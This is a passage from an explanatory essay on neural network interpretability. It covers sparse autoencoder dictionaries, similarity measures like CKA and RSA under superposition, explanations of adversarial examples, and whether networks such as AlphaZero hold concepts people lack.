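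Heap and colleagues did find that entries in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features, while entries from randomized networks tended to respond to one word or a few in every layer. They therefore conclude that a good average score can't show that a dictionary has found features the network learned, not that dictionaries find nothing in trained networks.

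Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network but made the dictionary partly random. Each entry started in a random direction, and training had to keep its cosine similarity to that direction at 0.8 or above. Descriptions of these entries scored 0.87, against 0.90 for a fully trained dictionary. The entries did as well on edits like the Paris one, scoring 0.73 against 0.72.

This limit still left the entries room to learn, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any feature at right angles to that point. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the editing score fell to about 0.6 and reconstruction also got worse. Even so, random directions did better than they should if these tests are meant to establish that a dictionary has found the network's own units.

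### Entries that nothing depends on

A dictionary entry can also track a property accurately and have no effect. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial languages with known grammars. One language consisted of arithmetic expressions with the operators written first, and the model had to track how many more parts were needed to complete each expression. One entry was active exactly when one more part was needed.

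If the model relied on this entry, holding it at its highest value should have made the model stop after one more part. The researchers tested sequences that needed one, two, four and eight more parts, setting the entry to its highest value, zero or its most negative value. The model always produced the correct number. In a simple English grammar, changing an entry for adjectives also had essentially no effect on which parts of speech the model produced.

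The model clearly kept count, so this isn't evidence that it lacked the concept. Other entries may have carried the same information, so that changing one would not disturb the rest. The experiments show that an entry can be a good indicator of a concept without being the part of the code that later steps use. Menon and colleagues propose adding a term to the loss that rewards entries for affecting the output, and they report early success in these small languages.

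The choice of autoencoder design can also change how cleanly the network appears to separate nouns from verbs. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) trained several designs on a transformer that had learned the same kind of English grammar. In all but one, some entries were active together across different parts of speech.

### Is there a fact about which concepts a network has?

These results cast doubt on the idea that a network holds familiar concepts in an unfamiliar basis. That idea suggests that the activations encode a single list of concepts. If several dictionaries fit equally well, it may be unclear which one is the list, and therefore whether two systems share it.

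Uncertainty about which features a network has need not extend to what it can distinguish. The dictionaries for colours and shapes list either six features or nine, but on either account the network can tell a blue square from a red one. Researchers can check this without a dictionary by testing whether later steps process the two squares differently, as with the cats and cars in InceptionV1.

Having a concept requires grouping things together as well as telling them apart. Suppose researchers show the network a blue pentagon, a shape that neither dictionary includes. If later steps treat it like other blue things, the network groups by colour, and a list of nine compounds leaves this out. If they don't, the compounds may be the better description. Which dictionary better describes the network is therefore a question of fact that interventions and new inputs can help answer.

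Sometimes no such test will favour either list. There may then be no fact about whether "blue square" is one concept or two, just as there may be none about whether a person who knows what a blue square is has a separate concept for it. This uncertainty doesn't make the network more alien, since every entry on both lists is familiar. It would matter more if one dictionary had familiar entries, another had entries that nobody could understand, and both predicted everything the network did. Nobody has reported such a pair. Paulo and Belrose found differences between runs, but these are mostly between entries that are hard to describe and entries with ordinary descriptions.

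So the distinction between code and concept still holds, but in a weaker form. Researchers can show that a network makes a particular distinction or uses a particular grouping, and that people do too. They can't yet show that the network has one complete list of concepts, familiar or not.

Defenders of the method can accept this, because even a dictionary that isn't unique can help researchers find things to test in other ways. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task. Korznikov and colleagues say that their results count against current ways of evaluating dictionaries, not against sparse autoencoders in general. Liu and colleagues, who use dictionaries to compare networks, found that dictionaries trained without access to the true features could still partly recover them from compressed activations. Peng and colleagues had already argued in 2025 that researchers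 should use the method to discover unknown concepts instead of acting on known ones.

### Labels that are nearly right

Researchers looking for unknown concepts run the opposite risk of finding an alien concept and giving it a familiar name. The usual scoring method makes this mistake easy.

Suppose legal passages make up 2% of all text, and an entry responds to one in ten of them, selected by some quality that nobody has named. A language model is given the strongest examples and labels them "legal text". The test then uses 50 passages that activate the entry and 50 random ones that don't. The label is right about all of the first 50, since they are all legal, and wrong about roughly one of the others. It scores about 99%, even though it wrongly predicts activity for nine out of ten legal passages.

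A better test would include legal passages that don't activate the entry. If no ordinary description separates these from the passages that do, the entry might follow an unfamiliar distinction. But absorption might also have left gaps in the entry, so researchers would still need to check whether later steps make the same distinction.

Some dictionary entries with low scores are probably noise or mixtures, but an alien concept would look much the same. Researchers who want clearly named entries have a reason to prefer designs and settings that produce fewer badly described ones, which could also remove alien concepts.

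Pierucci and colleagues argue more broadly that the literature is not an "unbiased census" of what models represent. Like probes, many methods for finding steering directions start from a property that somebody has already described. Sparse autoencoders don't, but researchers still tend to judge them by whether people can name the results. Pierucci and colleagues compare the situation to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens in such a large universe. They suggest that familiar concepts may dominate the results because the search methods favor them.

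This doesn't show that alien concepts are common, since a biased search would return mostly familiar concepts whether or not there were others to find.

Some newer methods depend on words even more directly. Pierucci and colleagues describe the Jacobian lens, which looks for patterns of activity that make particular words more likely later in the model's output. Natural language autoencoders translate activations into a written description, then rebuild them from the description alone. Researchers can compare the original and rebuilt activations to measure how much the words leave out. But an autoencoder that translates poorly would lose information even if every concept were ordinary.

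### What the dictionary leaves out

Every dictionary leaves a remainder, y − ŷ, the part of the activations that it doesn't reproduce. This remainder isn't necessarily the part of the network's computation that people can't understand.

But the remainder can consist entirely of ordinary concepts. In the example with two neurons, a dictionary with entries for only cats and cars gives zero for both when the input is text, so the whole activation vector is left over, and the missing concept is "text". Leask and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2, where the smallest dictionary missed "make sure", among other things. Going from 768 entries to 98,304 reduced the average error by 58%, so a larger dictionary could capture much of the original remainder.

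Other parts of the remainder come from the method. The activity penalty makes features look fainter than they are, and the difference ends up in the error. Features that lie along curves are hard to rebuild from a few straight directions, even when they represent familiar concepts such as weekdays. Chanin and colleagues also cite work showing that some of the error doesn't break down into directions.

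The size of the remainder is also a poor guide to its importance. With the largest GPT-2 dictionary, replacing the activations with their reconstruction harmed the model's predictions only 2% as much as setting them to zero did. But this figure is an average over ordinary text, and a rare ability could depend almost entirely on the remainder.

Researchers can test for this by removing the remainder and seeing which abilities suffer. If an ability suffers, the network was using something the dictionary missed. If larger dictionaries and dictionaries of other designs also miss it, it is a reasonable place to look for an unfamiliar concept, though a curved representation of a familiar concept would give the same result.

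A small remainder doesn't rule out alien concepts either, because a dictionary can reproduce an alien concept as one of its entries. That entry may already have a name, such as "legal text".

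## Two cases where code and content were confused

In at least two areas, researchers have confused how networks store features with which features they have. One is network comparison, where two networks can get a low similarity score because they store the same features differently. The other is the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. Some researchers took these examples as evidence that networks rely on patterns people can't grasp.

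### Can networks with different codes share concepts?

In the 1980s the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a neural network's concepts are positions in its activation space, and that two concepts are similar if their positions are close together. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that this works only within a single space. Before we can say that your concept "dog" is close to mine, we have to know that our spaces have the same dimensions. But deciding whether two dimensions mean the same thing is the kind of problem the theory was supposed to solve.

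*Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (2024) points out that Fodor and Lepore imagined a space in which each dimension stands for a property, such as blueness or height. In a distributed code, neurons don't each stand for a single property, so matching them one by one would fail even for two networks with identical features.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that matching dimensions is unnecessary. They gave two networks the same inputs, measured the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs in each network, and correlated the two lists of distances. This correlation stays the same if either space is rotated, reflected, shifted or evenly stretched, and the networks can have different numbers of neurons.

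Laakso and Cottrell tried this on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network received the light readings in one of four formats, which they compared to the senses of different species. They trained five networks on each format, from different random starting weights. Distances in networks with the same format had correlations above 0.87. Between networks with different formats, the correlations were above 0.8 for three of the formats and somewhat lower for the fourth, which only numbered the samples in order.

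The three formats that agreed best were already correlated before any training, and every network learned the same five labels. Still, the experiment showed that networks can arrange their inputs in similar ways even when those inputs are encoded in different formats. Under superposition, however, networks with the same features often arrange their inputs differently.

Fodor and Lepore (1999) also objected, in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, that while identical things are the same in every respect, similar things are always similar in some particular respect, and it can matter which. A fake diamond may look just like a real one, but nobody wants to pay the same for it. They were criticizing theories of meaning, but the objection applies equally to a similarity score between two networks, which may combine what the networks represent with how they store it.

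### What the scores compare

The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes the literature as full of competing ways to compare two networks or brains. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is close to what Laakso and Cottrell did. A researcher makes a table for each network showing how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs, then correlates the two tables. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) has become the standard method in machine learning. Its linear version subtracts each neuron's average activation, then compares tables of dot products.

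Liu and colleagues worked out what these methods measure when both networks are in superposition. Suppose one network encodes its features as y = Az and the other encodes the same features as y = Bz. For two inputs with feature lists z and z′, the dot product of the first network's activations is

(Az)ᵀ(Az′) = zᵀGz′, where G = AᵀA.

G is the Gram matrix of the code. It has a row and a column for each feature, and each entry is the dot product of two feature directions. The diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the directions, and the off-diagonal entries are the overlaps that cause interference. The second network has its own Gram matrix, H = BᵀB.

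Now assume that the features are uncorrelated with each other and that each has an average of zero and a variance of one. Over many pairs of inputs, the average product of zᵀGz′ and zᵀHz′ is then the sum of the products of matching entries in G and H. So the correlation between the two networks' tables is approximately

score = Σ GᵢⱼHᵢⱼ / √(Σ Gᵢⱼ² × Σ Hᵢⱼ²).

Linear CKA gives the same result. Its formula now depends only on the two codes, not on the feature values. If one code is a rotation of the other, then G = H and the score is 1, as Laakso and Cottrell would want. But if the features overlap in different ways, the score falls even though both networks encode the same list z.

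For example, suppose two networks each store "cat", "car", "text" and "dog" in two neurons. The first uses one neuron for cat (positive) and car (negative), and the other for text (positive) and dog (negative). The second pairs cat with text and car with dog instead. Either network can exactly recover what is in a photograph that shows only one of the four. Each network's Gram matrix has four 1s on the diagonal, four −1s off it, and 0s everywhere else, but the −1s are in different places in the two matrices. The products of matching entries therefore add up to 4, and the squares in each matrix add up to 8, so the score is 4/8, or 0.5, even though the networks store the same features.

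Larger networks can do much worse. Liu and colleagues considered two networks with m neurons and n features whose codes are random and unrelated, with each entry of A and B drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. We can find the expected sums by counting entries:

- Each of the n diagonal entries averages m in both matrices, so their products add up to nm². The products of the other entries average zero because the overlaps in one network are unrelated to those in the other.
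- Within one matrix, the squares of the diagonal entries add up to n(m² + 2m). Each of the n(n − 1) other entries has an average square of m. The total is nm(m + n + 1).

Dividing the first sum by the second gives an expected score of about

m / (m + n + 1).

With 100 neurons and 1,000 features, this is 100/1,101, or about 0.09. The diagonal entries, the part the two networks have in common, contribute about 10 million to the sum of squares in each matrix. Each overlap is much smaller, but there are 999,000 of them, and together they contribute about 100 million.

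The networks share every feature, though a researcher who saw a score of 0.09 might conclude that they have almost nothing in common. If only a few features are active at once, both networks probably hold enough information to recover them all. With five active features, for example, the quantity k ln(n/k) from compressed sensing is only about 26.

Liu and colleagues checked the formula by simulating networks with 1,000 features, of which between 2 and 64 were active at once. They drew 200 pairs of random codes for each network size, and the average scores closely matched the predictions. Because unrelated random codes are the worst case, the researchers also trained pairs of codes on 1,024 features, rewarding each code only for letting a decoder recover the features. Codes that started from different random weights still ended up with different overlaps. The activations became less similar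 as the researchers compressed the features into fewer neurons. The features recovered from one network still predicted the other network's activations almost perfectly, until there were too few neurons to recover them.

### When sharing less scores higher

Besides being too low, the score may put pairs of networks in the wrong order. Liu and colleagues showed that two networks that share only some of their features can score higher than two that share all of them, a problem they call rank inversion.

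The two networks in the example above share all four features and score 0.5. Another pair of networks has four neurons each and one feature per neuron. One network has "cat", "car", "text" and "dog", and the other has "lamp" instead of "dog". Because the features don't overlap within either network, each Gram matrix has four entries of 1, three of them in the same places, so the score is 3/4. This pair shares fewer features but scores higher because neither network compresses its features.

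The random codes give the same result on a larger scale. Suppose a network stores 1,000 features in 300 neurons. If we count entries the same way, another network with all the same features in 100 neurons would score about 0.14 against it, while a 300-neuron network with only 700 of those features would score about 0.16. In their simulations, Liu and colleagues varied the shared fraction from 70% to 100% and also found cases where networks that shared fewer features scored higher.

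This makes it risky to infer from a higher RSA or CKA score that one AI model is closer to the human brain than another, or has more human concepts. The higher-scoring model may just have more neurons for its features. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues make a related criticism of RSA. They argue that researchers have reached contradictory conclusions about whether artificial networks resemble primate vision, partly by drawing incorrect inferences about mechanism from these comparisons.

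Liu and colleagues regard RSA and CKA as sound measures of how similar two sets of activations are. The mistake, in their view, is to treat that similarity as a measure of how many features two networks share. Their calculations assume that features are uncorrelated and that different networks arrange them differently. But some arrangements may be widely shared. For example, animals of different species have similar cells for simple visual patterns and for faces, which suggests that brains reliably assign neurons to some important features.

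### Comparing the recovered features

The obvious remedy is to recover the features first and compare those. Dictionaries trained on the same network can contain different features, so this can't give an exact count of shared features, but it might reveal some of the similarity that is hard to see in the code.

Liu and colleagues tried it on DINO and CLIP, two families of vision models, using 50,000 photographs. For each pair of layers, they trained two sparse autoencoders with a common dictionary, so that either network's activations could be turned into the same sparse list. For most pairs, the sparse list from one network predicted the other network's activations better than the first network's raw activations did, even on photographs not used to train the autoencoders.

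We would expect this result if the networks shared features in different codes, but the training makes it a weak test. The researchers trained each sparse list to reconstruct both its own network's activations and the other network's, so it isn't surprising that the list predicts the other network's activations well. The list also has twice as many entries as the layer has neurons, so it provides more variables to predict from.

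In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) had earlier trained a separate autoencoder for each network. They mostly used a stricter measure, soft matching, which pairs the neurons of one network with those of another and averages the correlations. This measure is very sensitive to the code. If one network has a neuron for a single feature and the nearest match in the other mixes that feature equally with two others, their correlation can be only 1/√3, or about 0.58.

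They began with pairs of small networks that stored up to 64 known features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The two networks in each pair differed only in their random starting weights, yet they arranged their shared features differently. With 16 or 32 neurons, matching dictionary entries instead of neurons raised the score considerably. With 8 neurons it lowered the score, perhaps because those two networks had stored different features. If so, the lower score may have been accurate.

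Results from full-size image classifiers were mixed. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet50s and pairs of vision transformers, with different starting weights within each pair. Matching dictionary entries raised the score in the deep layers of both architectures but lowered it in a middle layer of ResNet50. They suggest that the middle layer had simpler features that needed little disentangling, so the autoencoder's errors outweighed any benefit.

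A second measure, linear regression, uses weighted sums of one network's activity to predict the other's. Replacing the first network's neurons with dictionary entries generally improved the predictions, but replacing both networks' neurons usually made them worse than they were with the original neurons. The researchers suspect that the errors of the two imperfect dictionaries add up.

They then used regression to predict activity in the human visual cortex from the same two architectures. The brain data came from scans of four people who had each viewed 10,000 images three times. For one person, dictionary entries predicted the activity better than the networks' neurons did, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the transformer. The other three people showed very similar patterns. The autoencoders had never been trained on brain data, so they can't have learned to imitate it.

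That is some evidence that these networks have more in common with human vision than a comparison of neurons suggests. But Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders may have built new representations that happen to predict brain activity well, rather than recovering features the networks use. They are also unsure whether brains use superposition at all. And a brain scan measures the combined activity of many thousands of neurons at each point, so even a perfect prediction wouldn't show that the network and the person draw the same fine distinctions.

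### Are networks converging?

The best-known claim based on similarity scores is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed in 2024. They argued that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. If that is right, and people's concepts fit the same model, alien concepts should become rarer as AI improves.

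Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the evidence was an effect of network size. One problem is that wide layers look similar by chance. Suppose two layers of 1,024 neurons each contain only random numbers, and a researcher compares them on 1,024 inputs. Counting entries as before, but with inputs in place of features, gives an expected linear CKA score of about 0.5. With 8,192 neurons in each layer, the expected score is about 0.89. This inflation disappears when there are far more inputs than neurons, so it doesn't affect the calculations of Liu and colleagues.

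The other problem is that researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so they have more chances of a high score even if no layers correspond.

To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that, for example, each image was compared with the wrong caption. They repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers, on many such shuffles. They then counted only the part of a real score that was above about the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores.

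They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text. Before the correction, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86. Afterwards it was 0.45, and the scores did not rise systematically with model size. A different measure, based on whether two networks agree on the ten nearest neighbours of each input, barely changed, and its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. Two networks of any width would agree on about 1% of neighbours by chance.

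Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the weaker Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other but not on how far apart they are. They present this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, similarly arrange possible kinds of agreement in a hierarchy, with the Platonic claim at the top and the available evidence near the bottom.

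Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models score higher because they compress their features less, so a rising score could come from cleaner codes even if the models' concepts never changed. But superposition could also hide agreement between models, and the correction for chance doesn't restore it, so a flat CKA score doesn't show that their concepts have failed to converge. Liu and colleagues expect compression to disturb neighbours less than distances, which would fit the new results, but they haven't worked out the mathematics for neighbours.

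Agreement on neighbours is closer to agreement on concepts, because both concern which things belong together. But it is a coarse test, because two networks might both put a photograph of a spaniel near other photographs of dogs even if one uses a distinction between spaniels that the other lacks. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) goes further and argues that the Platonic hypothesis risks mistaking spurious correlations for genuine representation. It suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may need to take into account how systems use their representations in tasks.

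Even complete agreement between networks wouldn't show that they agree with people, since they might all have learned the same alien concept. Some researchers have seen adversarial examples as a case of this, because a change that fools one network often fools others but has no effect on people.

### Mislabelled images that teach the right answer

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether these tiny changes carry real information. They define a feature as any number that can be calculated from the input, whether or not a network represents it. Suppose the label y is +1 for images of cats and −1 for everything else. A feature f is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of y × f(x) over images x is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted small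 change to each image.

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. For example, a faint pattern might average +0.1 in photographs of cats and −0.1 in other photographs. If the attacker can shift it by 0.2 in either direction, they can swap the two averages, which would mislead a classifier that relied on the pattern.

To see whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues took a photograph of, for example, a dog and changed it very slightly until an ordinary model classified it as a cat. They then labelled the changed photograph "cat", though it still looked like a dog to a person. They built a training set this way, trained a new classifier on it from scratch, and tested that classifier on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

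They made two versions of the training set. In one, they chose each image's new label at random. In the other, they gave every image in a category the same wrong label, so every dog became a cat, for example. The table shows how often the classifiers labelled normal photographs correctly, for CIFAR-10 (a collection of small images in ten categories) and a restricted version of ImageNet.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
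|---|---|---|
| Normal, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed, with random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed, with a fixed wrong label for each category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The results for fixed wrong labels are the most striking. A classifier that learned only what people can see in those images would learn to call dogs cats, and on normal photographs it would do worse than guessing, which is right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The random-label results might have another explanation, that the changes slightly strengthen ordinary visible features of the new category. Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up by Gabriel Goh, who found that this could explain a small part of the accuracy.

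The tiny changes must therefore contain information that classifiers use to recognize real cats. This could also explain why one attack fools many networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images whose wrong labels followed a fixed rule. The architectures that learned the most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks on the original classifier.

The experiment doesn't show that people couldn't understand the information. Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but being brittle doesn't make a feature incomprehensible. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may fail to recognize these features because our eyesight isn't sharp enough or because our minds can't grasp patterns spread across a whole image. Only the second reason would make the features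 hard to understand. The same article describes a study in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image. They did well above chance on most of the images, so people can see at least some of what affects the networks.

### Attacks that use interference

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) attribute the attacks to how networks store features. Few features are active at once, so the small constants that networks subtract before each ReLU normally keep interference under control. But an attacker can choose many small changes that all interfere with one reading in the same direction.

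Suppose a layer stores 100 features in 20 neurons, using directions of length 1 spread as evenly as possible. The squares of one direction's dot products with all 100 directions, including itself, add up to 100/20, or 5. An attacker who changes the features by a vector of length ε can therefore move that feature's reading by up to √5 × ε before the ReLU, compared with ε if the directions didn't overlap. Superposition thus makes each reading more than twice as sensitive, and most of that attack goes into features unrelated to the target. In a deep network, the attacker can do this again at every layer.

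On this account, the change to the image looks like noise because it combines traces of many unrelated features. Looking for a single strange pattern in it would be the same mistake as looking for what cats and cars have in common.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in small networks with these dimensions, extending an experiment by Elhage and colleagues. They trained 30 networks on data in which the features ranged from always present to present 10% of the time. As before, rarer features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped when the networks stored features in opposite pairs. With the earlier team's attack method, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99.

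They then intervened in the other direction with adversarial training, which teaches a network to give the right output on attacked inputs as well as normal ones. This made the networks harder to attack and reduced the number of features they stored. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about twice as high in a normally trained network as in an adversarially trained one. Some networks became more resistant than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the overlaps probably matters as well as the amount.

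For a real image classifier, ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, and not the reverse, because nobody knows how to change superposition in a full-size network without changing other things. They compared versions trained to resist adversarial attacks of different strengths. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more resistant versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. But the activations of resistant networks may vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap.

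In the last stage of ResNet18, a normal image activated about 126 dictionary entries on average, and an image altered by a strong attack activated about 351. We would expect this increase if attacks work through many features at once. However, an image altered by a weaker attack activated only about 128, so not every attack produces a clear increase at that stage.

These experiments make superposition a likely cause of adversarial examples, but they can't show how much of the problem it accounts for in real networks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proposes the same link, also using toy models and public datasets.

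### Which features adversarial training removes

Gorton and Lewis didn't explain why adversarial training should reduce superposition. Elimadi (2026) proposes in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that the network stops storing non-robust features, so it has fewer features to fit into the same number of neurons.

Elimadi used the same kind of toy network, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, but multiplied 30 of the features by 6.0 to make them strong and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them faint. Elimadi labelled the strong features robust and the faint ones non-robust. At each of four levels of sparsity, the adversarially trained network kept the 30 strong features and dropped the 70 faint ones. At the two highest levels, a normally trained network kept all 100.

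The relative sizes of the features and the attack explain much of this. At the highest level of sparsity, about three strong features are active in a typical input, each with a value between 5.4 and 6. The attacker may change the input by about 1, a tenth of its average length. A faint feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker can easily hide it or fake it. Ignoring a faint feature raises the network's squared error by at most 0.2², or 0.04, while storing it lets an attack add an error of about 1. Ignoring a strong feature can raise the squared error by as much as 36, so it is worth storing despite the attacks.

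So the result was close to certain once the features had these sizes, though it does show that training finds the better option. The set-up also leaves out part of Ilyas and colleagues' original definition, which requires a non-robust feature to help predict a label. Elimadi's networks have no labels and only reconstruct their inputs, so Elimadi calls the set-up an approximation.

### Why both explanations can be right

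Ilyas and colleagues describe which patterns in the data can help a classifier, while Gorton and Lewis describe what happens when a network stores many patterns in too few neurons. A network can be vulnerable for either reason alone. A classifier could give each of 100 faint, useful features its own neuron, and an attacker could reverse all of them with small changes to the input. Or a network could store only strong features, but in so few neurons that interference makes it easy to fool.

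The two causes also reinforce each other. A network trained only for accuracy benefits from every useful feature, including faint ones. The more features it stores, the more they overlap, and the easier it is to attack the strong ones through the faint ones. Adversarial training makes faint features harmful, and dropping them leaves more room for the rest.

It is harder to say which account better explains why the mislabelled images worked. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks contain interfering combinations of useful parts of the original classifier, from which a new classifier can learn, but they didn't repeat the experiment to test this. Preetum Nakkiran, whose work Ilyas and colleagues discuss, constructed adversarial examples that teach a new classifier nothing useful about normal images. So at least some attacks seem to work without using any feature of the data that generalizes,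 and interference may be one reason they work.

Neither account requires the features to be alien. A feature is "non-robust" if an attacker can easily reverse or swamp it, regardless of what it means. In Elimadi's data, adversarial training would drop an ordinary feature, such as "has whiskers", if we multiplied it by 0.2, and would keep a feature that no person could understand if we multiplied it by 6.

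The same is true of photographs. Suppose every picture of a ship in a collection were 1% bluer than the other pictures. A classifier could use this tint to identify ships, and an attacker could remove it. Nobody would notice the tint by eye, but anyone could understand it from a one-sentence description.

Some non-robust features may still be alien, because the accuracies in the table show only that the changes contain useful information. A classifier could reach 43.7% by using thousands of faint traces of fur, ears and wheels, or patterns that nobody has described. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to isolate a single non-robust feature, strengthen it until people could see it, and test whether people could learn to recognize it in new images.

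## Do networks have concepts that people lack?

Researchers ran a test of this kind in chess. They isolated directions in the activations of AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any person, and tried to teach grandmasters what those directions stood for. The results are relevant to a disagreement about what people should expect to find in a capable network once they can decode its activations.

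### Three predictions

Eliezer Yudkowsky takes the bleakest view, asserting both a coding difference and a conceptual one. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the website of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, he gives two reasons why nobody knows what the language model GPT-3 is thinking. The first, a coding difference, is that "the matrices are opaque". The second, a conceptual difference, is that their contents are very likely "incredibly alien" and wouldn't translate well into human thinking even if we could see them.

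He cites no experiment for the second, but the previous item in his list suggests an argument. Words are only traces of human thought, and the thinking that produces them never gets into a dataset. A network that learns to predict words would then have to find its own way of producing them. Training rewards correct predictions regardless of which concepts the network uses to make them.

John Wentworth, who also works on AI alignment, expects much more overlap. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that the structure of the world leads many different kinds of mind to the same concepts. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but predicting its effects from across the room takes only a few summary quantities, such as temperature and pressure. Any system, human or network, that makes such predictions with limited memory has a reason to track those quantities.

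People may still lack some natural concepts. Temperature was worth tracking long before anyone could measure it, and a network might find the next such concept before people do. People would then have a good chance of learning it, because it would help them predict the same things as the network.

A third view is that the answer depends on a network's ability. In 2019 Evan Hubinger reported a conjecture by Chris Olah that the simplest models are easy to understand, while somewhat better ones are harder because they can't yet form clean concepts and use confused ones instead. Olah conjectured that the concepts become clearer as models approach human ability, then increasingly alien as models surpass it.

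Researchers using sparse autoencoders have found familiar features in language models, which is evidence that not everything in these models is alien. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because researchers prefer features they can name. We can infer little from these features about systems that do something better than people can, and the three views differ most about those systems.

### Where people and networks overlap

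AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) could still predict many human chess concepts from its activations. They also found several factors that people could interpret, using a method that didn't start from human labels. Language models might share our concepts only because they learn from our writing. AlphaZero didn't learn from people, so its overlap with human players is better evidence for Wentworth's hypothesis. The predictions show that the activations contained the information, but not that AlphaZero used it.

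Another chess network seems to fit Olah's conjecture. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers, which the researchers describe as drifting toward "alien representations".

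A fall in probe accuracy shows that the familiar concepts became harder to read, but not what replaced them. In Othello-GPT, linear probes for black and white discs also did badly until researchers relabelled the discs "mine" and "yours". Accuracy may also fall because deep layers are used to choose a move and no longer need to record who controls the centre once earlier layers have taken that into account.

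Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about how closely language models' everyday concepts match people's. Xu and colleagues, in PNAS, gave models definitions and examined how the models represented the things defined. The similarities between these representations predicted people's judgements and matched patterns of brain activity. Shani and colleagues compared models' word embeddings with categories from classic psychology experiments. The models formed the same broad categories as people, such as birds and furniture, but captured less of the detail within them, for example that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. By the study's measure, the models compressed information more than people do.

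The studies may conflict partly because the researchers looked in different places. An embedding is what a model starts from, before it has processed any context, whereas a model given a definition has to infer which thing is meant. Both studies also rely on similarities between activations, which can change with how features are encoded even when the features stay the same. If Shani and colleagues are right, the models lack some distinctions that people make. That would be a conceptual difference, but not evidence that the models make distinctions people lack. Those would be hard to find in a study that starts from human categories.

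### Looking for new concepts in AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts without naming them first. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task, with the irrelevant parts removed. They assume that AlphaZero represents each concept as a direction in its activations.

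AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. For any position, the search gives a preferred line of play and several weaker lines. If a concept is the reason for a plan, it should usually be more strongly present along the preferred line. Let z⁺ be the activations at step t of the preferred line and z⁻ those at the same step of a weaker one. Schut and colleagues looked for a vector v such that

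v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step t,

and chose the one whose entries had the smallest sum of absolute values. This makes most of the entries zero. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons. Their activations are (3, 1) and then (4, 2) along the preferred line, and (1, 1) and then (2, 3) along the weaker line. The differences are (2, 0) and (2, −1). A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so we also require the preferred line's dot product to exceed the weaker line's by at least 1 each time. The smallest vector that works is (0.5, 0). It gives zero weight to the second neuron, which is never more active along the preferred line.

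The real layers had up to 16,384 neurons, and a concept could involve many of them. The method looks for directions, so it can work with a distributed code. Schut and colleagues compared each preferred line with weaker lines that branched off at different points, partly to avoid vectors that mixed several concepts.

They searched for new concepts where these seemed most likely, in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, rated only 75 points apart, chose different moves. They also measured how many dimensions the network's activations filled for AlphaZero's games and for grandmasters' games. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games filled 8,269 dimensions and the grandmasters' games filled 7,857. The inputs filled 728 dimensions for AlphaZero and 730 for the grandmasters, so more varied boards don't explain the difference.

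### Filtering the candidates

Most of the vectors represented nothing new or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways.

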